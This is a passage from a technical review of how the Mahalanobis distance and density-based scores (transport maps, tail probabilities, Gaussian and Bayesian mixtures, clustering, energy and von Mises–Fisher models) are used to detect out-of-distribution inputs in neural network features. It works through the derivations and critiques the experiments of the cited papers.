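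d²(0) = 2 log[½φ(0) / φ(4)] = 16 − 2 log 2 ≈ 14.6

so the midpoint is now far out, and both centres have a distance of almost exactly 0.

The density ratio also distinguishes the two points that a shared covariance could not. Suppose two equally common, well-separated classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3. A point 4.5 units from the mean has d² ≈ 20.3 for the narrow class and d² = 2.25 + 2 log 3 ≈ 4.4 for the wide class.

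The term 2 log 3 arises because the wide class has a lower peak, and it grows with the number of dimensions. If the wide class has three times the standard deviation in each of 1,024 directions, the term becomes 2 × 1,024 × log 3, or about 2,250. Nearly every member of the wide class then has a lower density than nearly every member of the narrow class. If a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, all the ID inputs it rejects would come from the wide class. It would also accept inputs 1.8 times as far from the narrow class's mean as that class's typical members. A developer can avoid this by estimating a density for each class and measuring each density relative to its own peak. For normal classes, this means giving each class its own covariance matrix.

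Rarity has a similar but much smaller effect. If two well-separated components have equal spread and weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the centre of the rare one has d² = 2 log 99 ≈ 9.2. In one dimension, only about 0.24% of normal samples have a squared distance that large, so a detector with a chi-squared threshold would reject even the centre of the rare component. In 1,024 dimensions, rarity still adds only 9.2, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the squared distance.

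The definition requires a density with a maximum. A gamma distribution with a shape parameter below 1, for example, has none, because its density grows without limit near zero. Points can still be ordered by density in such cases, but there is no maximum to measure from. Where the density is zero, the distance is infinite, so all points outside the range of the data tie. Features normalised to length 1 lie on a sphere, which has no volume, so they have no density in the full space. For them, f has to be a density per unit of surface area on the sphere.

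### Bregman divergences and a missing factor of two

Martos, Muñoz and González (2013), in *On the Generalization of the Mahalanobis Distance*, arrived at the density ratio through Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence starts from a strictly convex function ξ and measures how far ξ(x) lies above the tangent plane that touches ξ at y:

BD(x, y) = ξ(x) − ξ(y) − (x − y)ᵀ∇ξ(y)

The Bregman divergence BD(x, y) generated by ξ(x) = xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the squared Mahalanobis distance, (x − y)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − y). Each regular exponential family of distributions, such as the normal distributions with a fixed covariance or the gamma distributions with a fixed shape, has its own matching divergence. Martos and colleagues write the density of any member as proportional to exp(−½BD(x, μ)), so they take the logarithm of the density as the natural generalisation of the distance.

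This step is correct for the normal distribution, but in general it leaves out a factor b(x), which does not depend on the mean. The full relation is f(x) = b(x) exp(−BD(x, μ)). For the exponential distribution with mean 1, the divergence is BD(x, 1) = x − 1 − log x, and b(x) = 1/(ex). At x = 0.001, the divergence from the mean is about 5.9, although the density is within 0.1% of its peak. The divergence and the density ratio are therefore different generalisations, and the argument from exponential families does not favour the density ratio.

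The definitions also differ in their constant factors. Martos and colleagues define the squared distance as log[f(m)/f(x)], without the factor of 2, so for normal data it is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. They report that the Bregman divergence from the mode is twice their squared distance for a normal distribution and α/(α − 1) times it for a gamma distribution with shape α. As α grows, the gamma distribution approaches a normal one, so its constant should approach 2, but α/(α − 1) approaches 1. The constants disagree because the normal one assumes a density of the form exp(−½BD) and the gamma one assumes exp(−BD). Under the first convention, the gamma constant would be 2α/(α − 1), which approaches 2.

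For a single distribution, none of this affects the ranking of inputs. But comparing the distance with a chi-squared threshold requires the factor of 2.

### Density kernels

Martos, Muñoz and González (2014) dropped the exponential family and defined the distance for any unimodal distribution, meaning one with a single peak. Martos Venturini (2015), in *Statistical Distances and Probability Metrics for Multivariate Data, Ensembles and Probability Distributions*, sets out the construction in detail. It begins with a positive function h that orders points as the density does: if f(x) ≥ f(y), then h(x) ≥ h(y). The density kernel multiplies the values at two points, and the squared distance from x to the mode is minus the logarithm of the kernel:

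K(x, y) = h(x) h(y)

d²(x) = −log K(x, m) = −log h(x) − log h(m)

The choice of h determines the scale of the distance. To prove that the construction includes the Mahalanobis distance, Martos Venturini uses h(x) = exp(−D²(x)), which gives exactly D². In the experiments he uses h(x) = f(x)/f(m), which gives half of D² for normal data. Squaring that ratio would give D².

One of his four example kernels, K(x, y) = 1 + D²(x)D²(y), does not work. D² is zero at the mode of a normal distribution, so this kernel gives every point a distance of −log 1 = 0.

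The kernel adds little to the function h. If h(m) = 1, the dissimilarity between two points is the sum of their squared distances to the mode, so two identical points far from the mode have a large dissimilarity. The construction can therefore serve as a distance from a centre, but not between points.

### Estimating the order from a sample

Computing the density ratio directly would require an estimate of the density f. Martos and colleagues avoid this by estimating level sets, the regions where the density exceeds a given value. Their method uses a sparsity measure, a quantity that is larger where the density is lower, such as the distance to the k-th nearest sample point.

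1. Compute the sparsity measure at every sample point and sort the points from densest to sparsest.
2. For a chosen share of the sample, such as 90%, take the sparsity value at that position in the order as a threshold.
3. Treat the region where the sparsity measure is below the threshold as the densest region containing 90% of the distribution.
4. Repeat for other shares. The regions nest inside one another, and all points in the layer between two of them receive the same distance.

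Their theorem states that each estimated region approaches the correct one as the sample grows. The printed algorithm mistakenly keeps a share ν of the sample, while the theorem describes a region with probability 1 − ν.

The layers put points in order but do not supply the density values that the distance formula needs. Martos and colleagues correctly point out that outlier detection requires only the order, but this makes the method less novel than it looks. If the sparsity measure is the distance to the k-th neighbour, the method ranks inputs as a nearest-neighbour detector would, only more coarsely. It also loses linear invariance in finite samples, because stretching one coordinate can change which points are neighbours.

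### Experiments with the density-based distance

In three experiments, the researchers mixed a small share of outliers into a data set and flagged the 5% of points farthest from the centre under each distance. The table shows the percentage of outliers flagged under each distance.

| Data | Euclidean | Mahalanobis | Density-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated points with two peaks | 3.8 | 23.1 | 38.5 |
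| 200 simulated points along an arch | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 500 texture images, 32 features each | 25 | 35 | 100 |

The later theory assumes a single peak, so the two-peaked data fit it poorly. The outliers lay partly inside the main cloud, so no method could have found them all. False-positive rates were about 10% for all three distances, roughly twice the maximum that a rule flagging 5% of the points can produce. Because the rates were nearly equal, the comparison between the distances still seems fair.

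In the arch simulation, the outliers followed a second curve below the arch. Martos Venturini gives the noise a variance of 0.1, which would leave the curves only about two standard deviations apart, too close for perfect detection. A standard deviation of 0.1 would make the perfect result possible. But outliers near the ends of the arch should then also have large Mahalanobis distances, so the reported score of zero is hard to explain.

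The texture experiment is the closest to OOD detection, with 480 similar images and 20 of different materials. Flagging 5% means flagging 25 images, which matches the results for the Mahalanobis distance (7 outliers and about 18 false alarms). The density-based distance detected all 20 outliers, but its reported false-positive rate of 5.1% implies about 25 false alarms, so it flagged around 45 images. The Mahalanobis distance would probably have detected more than 7 outliers if it had also flagged 45.

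A fourth experiment classified 860 documents on three topics by their distance to each class. The density-based distance misclassified 2.8% of test documents, compared with about 7.0% for linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, which use covariance matrices. A support vector machine misclassified almost none. Martos and colleagues attribute the improvement to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from few documents. With 364 features and at most about 230 training documents per class, a class's sample covariance matrix cannot be inverted without correction. This result is therefore evidence about estimation, and we can infer little from it about whether non-normality harmed the older methods.

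### Transport to a normal distribution

The Mahalanobis distance is also the length of a whitened vector, and whitening turns normal data into standard normal data. For other distributions, a nonlinear map T can do the same, and the distance becomes

d(x) = ‖T(x)‖, where T(X) has the distribution N(0, I)

*Mahalanobis' Distance Beyond Normal Distributions* describes Mahalanobis's original idea as mapping random variables into a common frame of reference. It studies sufficient conditions for an extension to non-normal distributions to exist and be unique.

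Uniqueness needs attention because many maps produce a standard normal distribution. On a line, one could cut the data at the median, swap the two halves and then stretch the result into a normal shape. That would send points near the median to the extremes. Requiring T to be non-decreasing rules this out. As McCann (1995), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Measure-Preserving Maps*, notes, such a map is unique for almost every data point when no single value has positive probability. With F the cumulative distribution function of the data and Φ that of the standard normal, the map is

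T(x) = Φ⁻¹(F(x))

In more than one dimension, the corresponding requirement is that T be the gradient of a convex function. According to *Monge-Kantorovich Depth* (2014), McCann's work implies that such a map between a standard reference distribution and any given distribution exists and is essentially unique. If the variances are finite, it is also the optimal transport map, which minimises the average squared distance that points move. Whitening is the gradient of the convex function ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ^(−1/2)(x − μ), so for normal data the transport distance equals the Mahalanobis distance. Normalising flows are neural networks that learn an invertible map to a normal distribution, but not necessarily this one.

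*Multivariate Quantiles* (2024) describes a variant that maps the data to a unit ball instead of to a standard normal distribution. In one dimension the map is 2F(x) − 1, whose absolute value increases with that of Φ⁻¹(F(x)), so both variants rank points in the same order, but in more dimensions the rankings can differ. For normal data with unequal variances, the ball variant does not reproduce the Mahalanobis ellipsoids unless one whitens the data first. The obvious map for reproducing them directly, whitening followed by shrinking towards the origin, is not the gradient of any function.

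Linear invariance also depends on whitening. Suppose that T is the transport map for x and that y = Ax. The vector T(A⁻¹y) has a standard normal distribution, but its matrix of partial derivatives with respect to y is generally not symmetric. A transport map is a gradient, so its matrix must be symmetric, and the transport map for y is therefore generally a different one. For normal data, the two maps differ only by a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths, but for other data the lengths can differ. If the data are whitened first, any two linearly related versions differ only by a rotation or reflection, and the transport distance is the same for both. Whitening requires a finite covariance matrix.

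The larger problem is that transport can rank points in the wrong order. In the mixture of N(−4, 1) and N(4, 1), half of the probability lies below 0, so T(0) = Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. Transport therefore maps the sparse gap between the components to the centre of the normal distribution, where the distance is smallest. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance is also smallest in this gap.

Transport can also make common inputs look extreme. The exponential distribution with rate 1 has density e^(−x) and mode 0. At x = 0.001, the density-based squared distance is 2 × 0.001 = 0.002. But only 0.1% of the distribution lies below this point, so T(0.001) = Φ⁻¹(0.001) ≈ −3.1, which is 3.1 standard deviations from the mean. The transport distance is large because the point is near the edge of the distribution, even though training points are densest there.

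The map is also difficult to estimate from a sample. The ball variant of Hallin and colleagues pairs n training points with n target points spread evenly over the ball, so that the total squared distance between pairs is as small as possible. This defines the map only at the training points, and they extend it smoothly to the rest of the space. When the data occupy only part of the space, the theory determines the map only there. Many OOD inputs would fall outside that region, and their distance would depend on how the map is extended. The pairing algorithms of 2018 handled up to 20,000 points, far fewer than the roughly 1.3 million training images in ImageNet-1K.

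### The share of the distribution with lower density

Density values are difficult to interpret on their own. Suppose again that 1,024 features follow a multivariate Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The density-based distance is

d²(x) = (5 + 1,024) log(1 + q/5)

where q = (x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ) and S is the shape matrix. Its median over samples from the distribution is about 5,600. A chi-squared threshold of 1,100 would reject practically every ID input.

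Asking what share of the distribution has a density no higher than that of x avoids this problem:

p(x) = P(f(X) ≤ f(x))

This tail probability is near 1 at a single highest peak and near 0 where data are scarce. For a continuous distribution without regions of constant density, exactly 5% of ID inputs have p(x) below 0.05. Martos and colleagues' level sets are closely related to p(x). For example, a point on the boundary of the densest region containing 90% of the distribution has a tail probability of 0.1.

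The squared distance corresponding to p(x) is the value that a chi-squared variable exceeds with probability p(x), where the variable has as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. For normal data, this value is D²(x), because p(x) is the probability that the variable exceeds D²(x). A linear change of coordinates multiplies all densities by the same constant and leaves p(x) unchanged.

In the equal mixture, the only points with a lower density than the midpoint are those more than about 3.8 units beyond either centre, on the side away from the midpoint. Their total probability is about 0.000066, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 15.9. The midpoint therefore has a distance of about four standard deviations, which happens to match its distance from either component.

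A developer can estimate p(x) by counting how many held-out ID inputs have a lower estimated density than x. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the usual estimate is the count plus one, divided by 1,001, so it cannot fall below 1/1,001. In one dimension, this caps the squared distance at about 10.8. An input slightly beyond the held-out data and one far beyond it therefore receive the same distance, although their estimated densities may differ greatly.

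### What each definition sacrifices

The table compares squared distances in one dimension. In the last row, the common component is N(0, 1) and the rare one, which has a weight of 0.01, is N(10, 1).

| Point | Ordinary | Density | Transport | Tail probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between N(−4, 1) and N(4, 1) | 0 | 14.6 | 0 | 15.9 |
| Exponential, x = 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.002 | 9.6 | below 0.001 |
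| Exponential, x = 5 | 16 | 10 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Centre of the rare component | 49.3 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

Transport does not preserve the ordering, as the first two rows show, and it is linearly invariant only if the data are whitened first. However, the squared distances of ID inputs follow a chi-squared distribution exactly, whatever the distribution of the data. The ordering it gives may be good enough for data with one peak near the middle and thin tails on every side. Fitting a separate map to each class would remove the gaps between classes, but not gaps within a class.

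The density ratio agrees with the usual Mahalanobis distance when the data are normal, doesn't change under invertible linear transformations, and ranks points by their density under the training distribution. It is hard to compute because it requires an estimate of the density f even where there are few or no training points. The same distance can also correspond to different tail probabilities under different distributions. For the exponential distribution with rate 1, d² = 2x, so 14.7% of samples exceed the chi-squared threshold that 5% of normal samples exceed.

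The tail probability restores that relation but still requires an estimate of the density, and a finite held-out sample limits how finely it can distinguish extreme inputs. It also keeps any fault in how the density orders inputs. With the narrow and wide classes in 1,024 dimensions, a tail probability computed over both classes together would still reject mainly members of the wide class. Computing p(x) separately within each class and keeping the largest value would treat the classes equally.

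If a detector uses one density for all the data, the density ratio and the tail probability rank inputs identically, so they lead to the same decisions when the threshold is set on held-out ID inputs. Estimating f well matters much more than the choice between them.

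## Gaussian mixtures and other parametric densities

A parametric density is a formula with a fixed set of numbers to estimate, such as the mean and covariance of a normal distribution. Once a developer has fitted one to the training features, it gives a value everywhere. Far from every training point, that value depends almost entirely on the choice of formula, since there are no data to check it against.

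The detector of Lee and colleagues already implies a density of this kind. If each class is normal with the shared covariance Σ and class c makes up a share π_c of the data, all the features together follow a Gaussian mixture:

p(x) = Σ_c π_c N(x; μ_c, Σ)

The Mahalanobis score uses only the nearest class, while the mixture density adds up contributions from all of them.

### How closely the nearest class approximates the mixture

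Let D_c² be the squared distance from x to the mean of class c, and let M be the smallest of these, which is the Mahalanobis score. For C equally common classes,

−2 log p(x) = constant − 2 log Σ_c exp(−½D_c²)

The largest term in the sum is exp(−½M). The other C − 1 terms are positive and no larger, so the sum lies between exp(−½M) and C·exp(−½M). Therefore

M − 2 log C ≤ −2 log Σ_c exp(−½D_c²) ≤ M

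Apart from the constant, the score and minus twice the log-density differ by at most 2 log C. This bound is 4.6 for ten classes and 13.8 for 1,000. For comparison, the squared distance of a normally distributed input with 1,024 features from its own class mean has a standard deviation of about 45. If the scores of two inputs differ by more than 2 log C, the inputs have the same order under both measures.

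The gap is close to zero for an input near one class and far from the rest, and it reaches 2 log C only when all the classes are equally distant. An input between many classes therefore looks slightly more in-distribution under the mixture density than under the Mahalanobis score.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, makes the stronger claim that the score is a monotone transformation of the mixture's log-density. If so, a threshold on the score would be the best possible test against OOD inputs spread uniformly over the feature space. But the proof only bounds the difference between the score and the log-density, so the two could still rank inputs differently.

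M and the mixture density can rank points in opposite orders, even in one dimension. Suppose two equally common classes have means −2 and 2 and variance 1. The midpoint has M = 4 and the point 3.9 has M = 1.9² = 3.61, so 3.9 ranks as more typical of the training data under M. But the mixture density is higher at the midpoint, about 0.054 compared with 0.033 at 3.9.

The proof also drops the class frequencies partway through. With unequal frequencies, −2 log Σ_c π_c exp(−½D_c²) lies between M and M + 2 log(1/π), where π is the frequency of the nearest class. If that class makes up 0.01% of the data, the gap can reach 18.4. The correct conclusion is that the score is nearly optimal under the theorem's assumptions when the classes are few or well separated.

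Ray's experiments do not test the theorem, because the final detector passes the score and two other signals to a small network trained with noise and house-number images as example OOD inputs. The main finding is that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls features towards their class centres, lowers the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. Chance could explain the difference, because the 94.8% comes from a single run and the five runs with the penalty had a standard deviation of 0.85 points.

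### The spread of distances across classes

The Mahalanobis score discards the distances to all classes except the nearest. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that these also carry information. For ID inputs, one distance is usually small and the others are large and similar. For OOD inputs the drop at the nearest class is less sharp, so the distances vary less. Their score, written so that larger means more unfamiliar, is

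M − α · Var_c(D_c²)

where the variance is over classes and α is a positive constant. They compute the distances on features normalised to length 1, as in Mahalanobis++. The extra cost is negligible, because the detector has to compute every class distance anyway.

Adding the variance term does not give a better approximation to the mixture density, because the two corrections work in opposite directions. An input equally far from all classes gets the largest possible credit under the mixture and none from the variance term.

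Kim and Yoon justify the variance term with neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, and the class means become equally long and equally far apart. What the variance measures is easiest to see with Euclidean distance. Let u be a feature vector of length 1, and suppose that the class means have length R, sum to zero and are equally far apart. Then

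‖u − μ_c‖² = 1 + R² − 2uᵀμ_c

Var_c(‖u − μ_c‖²) = (4/C) Σ_c (uᵀμ_c)² = 4R² ρ(u) / (C − 1)

where ρ(u) is the squared length of the part of u that lies in the space spanned by the class means. In this idealised case, a vector pointing at one class mean and a vector pointing halfway between two of them have the same variance. The term therefore detects features that point outside the space of class differences, whether or not there is a sharp minimum. Kim and Yoon measured ρ directly and found that it was larger on average for ID inputs in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that had at least as many features as classes.

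One of their theorems guarantees a higher variance for ID inputs without assuming that those inputs lie in the space of the class means, but its condition is very strict. With 1,000 classes, the cosine between an OOD feature vector and each class mean must be below about 0.03 in absolute value, even in the most favourable case. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions would almost never satisfy this, so the method has to be justified by its experimental results.

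On ImageNet-1K, averaged over three networks and five OOD sets, the variance term lowered FPR95 from 47.4% for Mahalanobis++ to 44.7% and raised AUROC from 87.8% to 88.6%. The largest improvement was on the iNaturalist plants, where FPR95 fell from 22.2% to 16.1%, but on Textures it rose from 35.3% to 35.8%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 70.3% to 68.0%. The variance alone is a poor detector, with an FPR95 of 88.9% on ImageNet.

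The gain seems to depend on whether the network has enough feature dimensions for the assumed geometry, since 1,000 equally spaced means need at least 999. AUROC rose by about 1.2 points for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and for a Swin-B with 1,024, but by only 0.3 points for a ViT-B with 768. Three networks are too few to establish the pattern, but it fits the theory.

Kim and Yoon chose α on validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test sets. This overlap seems unlikely to explain the improvement. The gain was smaller on OpenImage-O than on iNaturalist, and a ratio-based version that needs no α did slightly better on the ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 40.0% against 41.3%.

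### The relative score as a likelihood ratio

A different way to change the score is to ask whether one class explains the features better than a broad description of all the training data does. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit a single Gaussian to all the training features together, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. If D₀² is the squared distance under this background Gaussian, the relative Mahalanobis score is

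min_c (D_c² − D₀²)

The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

log [N(x; μ_c, Σ) / N(x; μ₀, Σ₀)] = −½(D_c² − D₀²) + ½ log(det Σ₀ / det Σ)

The last term is the same for every input and class, so the relative score ranks inputs in the same order as the largest of these likelihood ratios.

The total covariance Σ₀ equals Σ + B, where B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, weighted by class size. It is possible to choose coordinates in which the overall mean is at the origin, Σ is the identity and B is diagonal with entries b_j. If m_cj is coordinate j of the mean of class c, then

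D_c² − D₀² = Σ_j [(z_j − m_cj)² − z_j² / (1 + b_j)]

In a direction where all the class means coincide, b_j and every m_cj are zero, so the term is zero for every input. B has at most C − 1 nonzero entries, so with ten classes and 512 features, at least 503 directions contribute nothing, while with 1,000 classes and 768 features, all the directions can contribute.

Ren and colleagues show why this matters with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions. Two classes have means of −1 and 1 in the first feature, the same mean in all the others, and a standard deviation of 0.25 throughout. The OOD inputs lie at −3 and 3 in the first feature, eight standard deviations from the nearest class. This adds 64 to their average squared distance, but the other 1,023 features add random variation to that distance with a standard deviation of about 45, which obscures much of the difference. The plain score's AUROC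 was 83.1%, while the relative score separated the inputs perfectly.

A network trained on CIFAR-100 showed a similar pattern. CIFAR-10 images differed from ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance but resembled them in the rest. A detector using only the best 76 directions reached an AUROC of 79.7%, close to the relative score's 81.1%, but choosing 76 required OOD examples.

The background distance alone is almost useless here, with an AUROC of 52.9%. The earlier finding that a score without class information works almost as well as the original holds for images that differ greatly from the training data, such as house numbers, but not for CIFAR-10 images shown to a CIFAR-100 network.

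The table gives AUROC in per cent on near-OOD tests. The genomics test uses DNA sequences from known and unknown bacteria, and CLINC uses requests to a digital assistant.

| Network and test | Plain | Relative | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Trained from scratch, genomics | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
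| Pretrained ViT, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| Pretrained BERT, CLINC | 75.5 | 92.0 | – |
| Fine-tuned ViT, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, CLINC | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, genomics | 55.9 | 72.0 | 72.0 |

The relative score helps most when the network has not learned the ID classes, so many of its features are unrelated to them. After fine-tuning, the plain score is slightly better in two of the three cases shown. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes the irrelevant features, though genomics is an exception. In the genomics network trained from scratch, the plain score's performance also fell from 66.2% to 53.1% during training, even as classification accuracy improved.

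These results made the relative score a standard baseline for near-OOD detection, but other Mahalanobis methods have since overtaken it. In Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 networks, its mean FPR95 was barely lower than the plain score's, and normalising the features helped much more than subtracting the background distance. The subtraction also leaves some faults in the covariance uncorrected. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting the covariance improves near-OOD detection with a ResNet-18 for both scores.

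A drawback of the cancellation, in principle, is that an input that is unusual only in directions where the class means coincide receives no penalty, however extreme it is.

### A mixture that leaves room for new classes

The background Gaussian may look like an arbitrary reference, but it also follows from a model of where new classes come from. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, start from a Dirichlet process mixture, a mixture model with no fixed number of components. Every new input has some probability of belonging to a class that the training data did not contain. The odds that x comes from a known class are

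Σ_c N_c p_c(x) / [α p_new(x)]

Here N_c is the number of training examples in class c, and p_c(x) is the density of that class, averaged over the remaining uncertainty about its parameters. The density p_new(x) is averaged over all the parameters that an unseen class might have. A larger constant α raises the prior probability of a new class, which changes the threshold but not the ranking of inputs.

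Suppose every class is normal with covariance Σ, and the class means are drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and covariance S. The mean of a new class is then another draw from this distribution, so p_new is normal with mean μ₀ and covariance S + Σ. If S is set to B, the covariance of the observed class means, then S + Σ is the total covariance and p_new is exactly the background Gaussian. With many examples per class, the log-odds are minus half the relative score plus a constant, apart from the small difference between summing over classes and taking the best one. The relative score therefore compares the hypothesis that an input belongs to a known class with the hypothesis that it belongs to a new class of the same general kind.

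Linderman and colleagues prove the connection differently. They set S to the total covariance and show that the two scores agree closely when the within-class variance is a tiny fraction of the total variance in every direction. That fraction is 1 in any direction where the class means coincide. Such a direction always exists when there are more features than classes, so the condition fails in that case.

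Their experiments agree with the simpler derivation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they set S to the covariance of the class means, and the mixture's AUROC matched the relative score's to within 0.01 points. On ImageNet-1K they used the total covariance, and the near-OOD results differed by 0.75 points.

#### A covariance for each class

The Bayesian model also offers a compromise between one shared covariance and a separate estimate for every class. Linderman and colleagues treat each class covariance as a draw from an inverse Wishart distribution, a standard distribution over covariance matrices, centred on the shared covariance. A number ν₀ controls how far classes may depart from it. The expected covariance of a class is then roughly

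[(ν₀ − d − 1) Σ + N_c S_c] / (ν₀ − d − 1 + N_c)

where S_c is the covariance of that class's own examples and d the number of features. A very large ν₀ gives back the shared covariance, and a value just above d + 1 leaves each class almost entirely to its own data. They fit ν₀ to the training features with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating the class parameters and updating ν₀. It typically converges in about ten rounds.

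Averaging over the uncertain covariance turns p_c and p_new into multivariate Student t densities. The contribution of a squared distance q then grows like log(1 + q/ν) rather than in proportion to q, so a single extreme distance counts for less. These heavy tails reflect only uncertainty about the covariance. The model still assumes normal features within each class, so it does not directly address the heavy tails found in networks such as SwinV2-B.

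Two simpler versions rotate the features to make the average class covariance diagonal, then ignore correlations. The diagonal version gives each class its own variance for each feature, with no link between features. The coupled version adds a scale factor per class, because Linderman and colleagues found that a class with a large variance in one feature tends to have a large variance in most others. Differences between classes in the length of their feature vectors would produce the same pattern.

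The table shows AUROC in per cent on OpenOOD. The CIFAR results use a ResNet-18 with 512 features, and the ImageNet results use a vision transformer with 768.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-1K near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.4 / 91.8 | 80.3 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 86.3 |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 85.4 / 90.2 | 58.9 / 69.3 | 79.0 / 92.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.4 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 80.0 / 92.6 |
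| Mixture, shared covariance | 89.8 / 92.4 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 79.3 / 92.7 |
| Mixture, full class covariances | 90.6 / 93.5 | 79.2 / 81.2 | 70.7 / 86.3 |
| Mixture, diagonal | 89.1 / 90.9 | 79.2 / 82.9 | 80.6 / 90.9 |
| Mixture, coupled diagonal | 88.3 / 90.7 | 78.1 / 79.3 | 81.0 / 90.7 |

A Gaussian mixture with full class covariances gives a modest improvement on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. On ImageNet-1K, however, its near-OOD AUROC is more than nine points below that of the relative score and also below that of softmax confidence. The coupled diagonal version on ImageNet-1K is one point better than the relative score on near-OOD images but almost two points worse on far-OOD images. It also classifies ID images less accurately, at 76.5% against 80.4%.

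A full covariance for 768 features has 295,296 separate entries, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. Linderman and colleagues attribute the poor result to overfitting and to using a single number, ν₀, to set the strength of the prior for the whole matrix. They found that performance stopped improving beyond about 128 dimensions.

The prior on the class means may also explain part of the diagonal version's advantage on ImageNet. In the full model, class means scatter around the overall mean in proportion to the class covariance, with one constant for all directions. But directions differ greatly in how much they separate the classes, and the relative score relies on these differences. The diagonal version has a separate constant for each feature.

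The results on synthetic data are more favourable. Linderman and colleagues simulated ten classes in two dimensions, with 20 training points each. When ν₀ was small, so that the class covariances differed a lot, the hierarchical models clearly beat the relative score, and the full-covariance version gained most. The advantage shrank as ν₀ grew. A relative score with a separately estimated covariance for each class performed well only when there were enough points per class. These tests favour the hierarchical models because both the training data and the outliers came from the model itself. They show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but in far fewer dimensions than network features have.

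Storing full covariance matrices for 1,000 classes and 768 features takes about 2.4 gigabytes in single precision, while diagonal ones take a few megabytes.

### Clusters instead of classes

All of these mixtures use class labels, which a network trained to predict a number does not have. Dua, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, find the components by clustering. Their method, TAPUDD, has four steps:

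1. Fit a Gaussian mixture with K components to the training features, without using labels.
2. Assign each training input to a component, and compute the mean and covariance of each resulting cluster.
3. For a new input, take the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any cluster, using that cluster's own covariance.
4. Repeat for several values of K and average the distances.

In their simulations, K takes the values 1 to 10, 16 and 32. Averaging avoids having to pick the best number of clusters, which would be difficult without OOD examples.

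The final score leaves out the cluster weights and the term log det Σ_c, so it differs from the log-density of the fitted mixture. In effect, it measures each cluster's density relative to that cluster's peak, which treats narrow and wide clusters alike.

Dua and colleagues tested the method on hand X-rays, using a network that predicts the patient's sex. They made the images darker or brighter and measured how well detectors picked out the altered ones. The average AUROC over all brightness levels was 82.0% for TAPUDD, 82.1% for a Mahalanobis detector that used the two class labels, and 67.8% for softmax confidence. With K fixed at 8, TAPUDD's average was 81.7%. Doing without labels therefore barely lowered AUROC in this test, although two labels carry little information about the structure of the features. The altered images show the same kind of object as the training data, so the result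 is weak evidence of how well the method detects new classes.

The main drawback is that each cluster needs enough points to estimate a full covariance matrix, which becomes harder as K increases. Spherical clusters would need fewer parameters, but Dua and colleagues found that k-means, which uses them, performed poorly on OOD inputs close to a cluster.

### Other exponential families

The normal distributions with a fixed covariance are one example of an exponential family. More generally, the features of class c could have the density

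p(x | c) = h(x) exp(θ_cᵀx − A(θ_c))

where θ_c is a vector of parameters, h is a function shared by all classes, and A(θ_c) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. To fit such a model by maximum likelihood, one chooses θ_c so that the mean of the distribution equals the mean of the class's training features.

As in the normal case, Bayes' rule cancels h(x) and leaves a softmax, here with w_c = θ_c and b_c = log π_c − A(θ_c). The mixture density over all classes is

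log p(x) = log h(x) + log Σ_c exp(w_cᵀx + b_c)

The second term depends only on the network's class scores, and its negative is a widely used detector called the energy score. Interpreting the energy score as a density assumes that h is constant. For normal features, log h(x) is −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, the cancelled term that the Mahalanobis score includes.

Leaving out h harms detection on some datasets but not others. In Kim and Yoon's experiments, the energy score had an average AUROC of 73.6% on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 87.8% with normalised features. On CIFAR-10, however, it had the lowest FPR95 of all 17 detectors in the main comparison, at 39.8%. Part of the difficulty is that training does not fully determine the energy, because adding the same linear function of x to every class score changes the energy but not the class probabilities.

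Choosing a suitable h is difficult. An exponential distribution for each feature excludes negative values, which ResNet features cannot take, but its density is highest at zero, so an input that produces no activation would score as the most familiar. Mahalanobis detectors already tend to accept inputs with short feature vectors, and this model would make that worse. A more flexible h makes A(θ_c) hard to compute, because it is an integral over hundreds of dimensions and has a simple formula for only a few families.

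### Densities on the sphere

Features normalised to length 1 need a density on the surface of a sphere. The simplest choice is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which for a unit vector u is

p(u | c) = k_d(κ) exp(κ m_cᵀu)

Here m_c is the central direction of class c, κ sets how tightly the class gathers around it, and k_d(κ) is the normalising constant. To fit the distribution, one averages the normalised training vectors of the class. The direction of the average is m_c. Its length r, which is close to 1 for a tight class, gives κ through the approximation

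κ ≈ r(d − r²) / (1 − r²)

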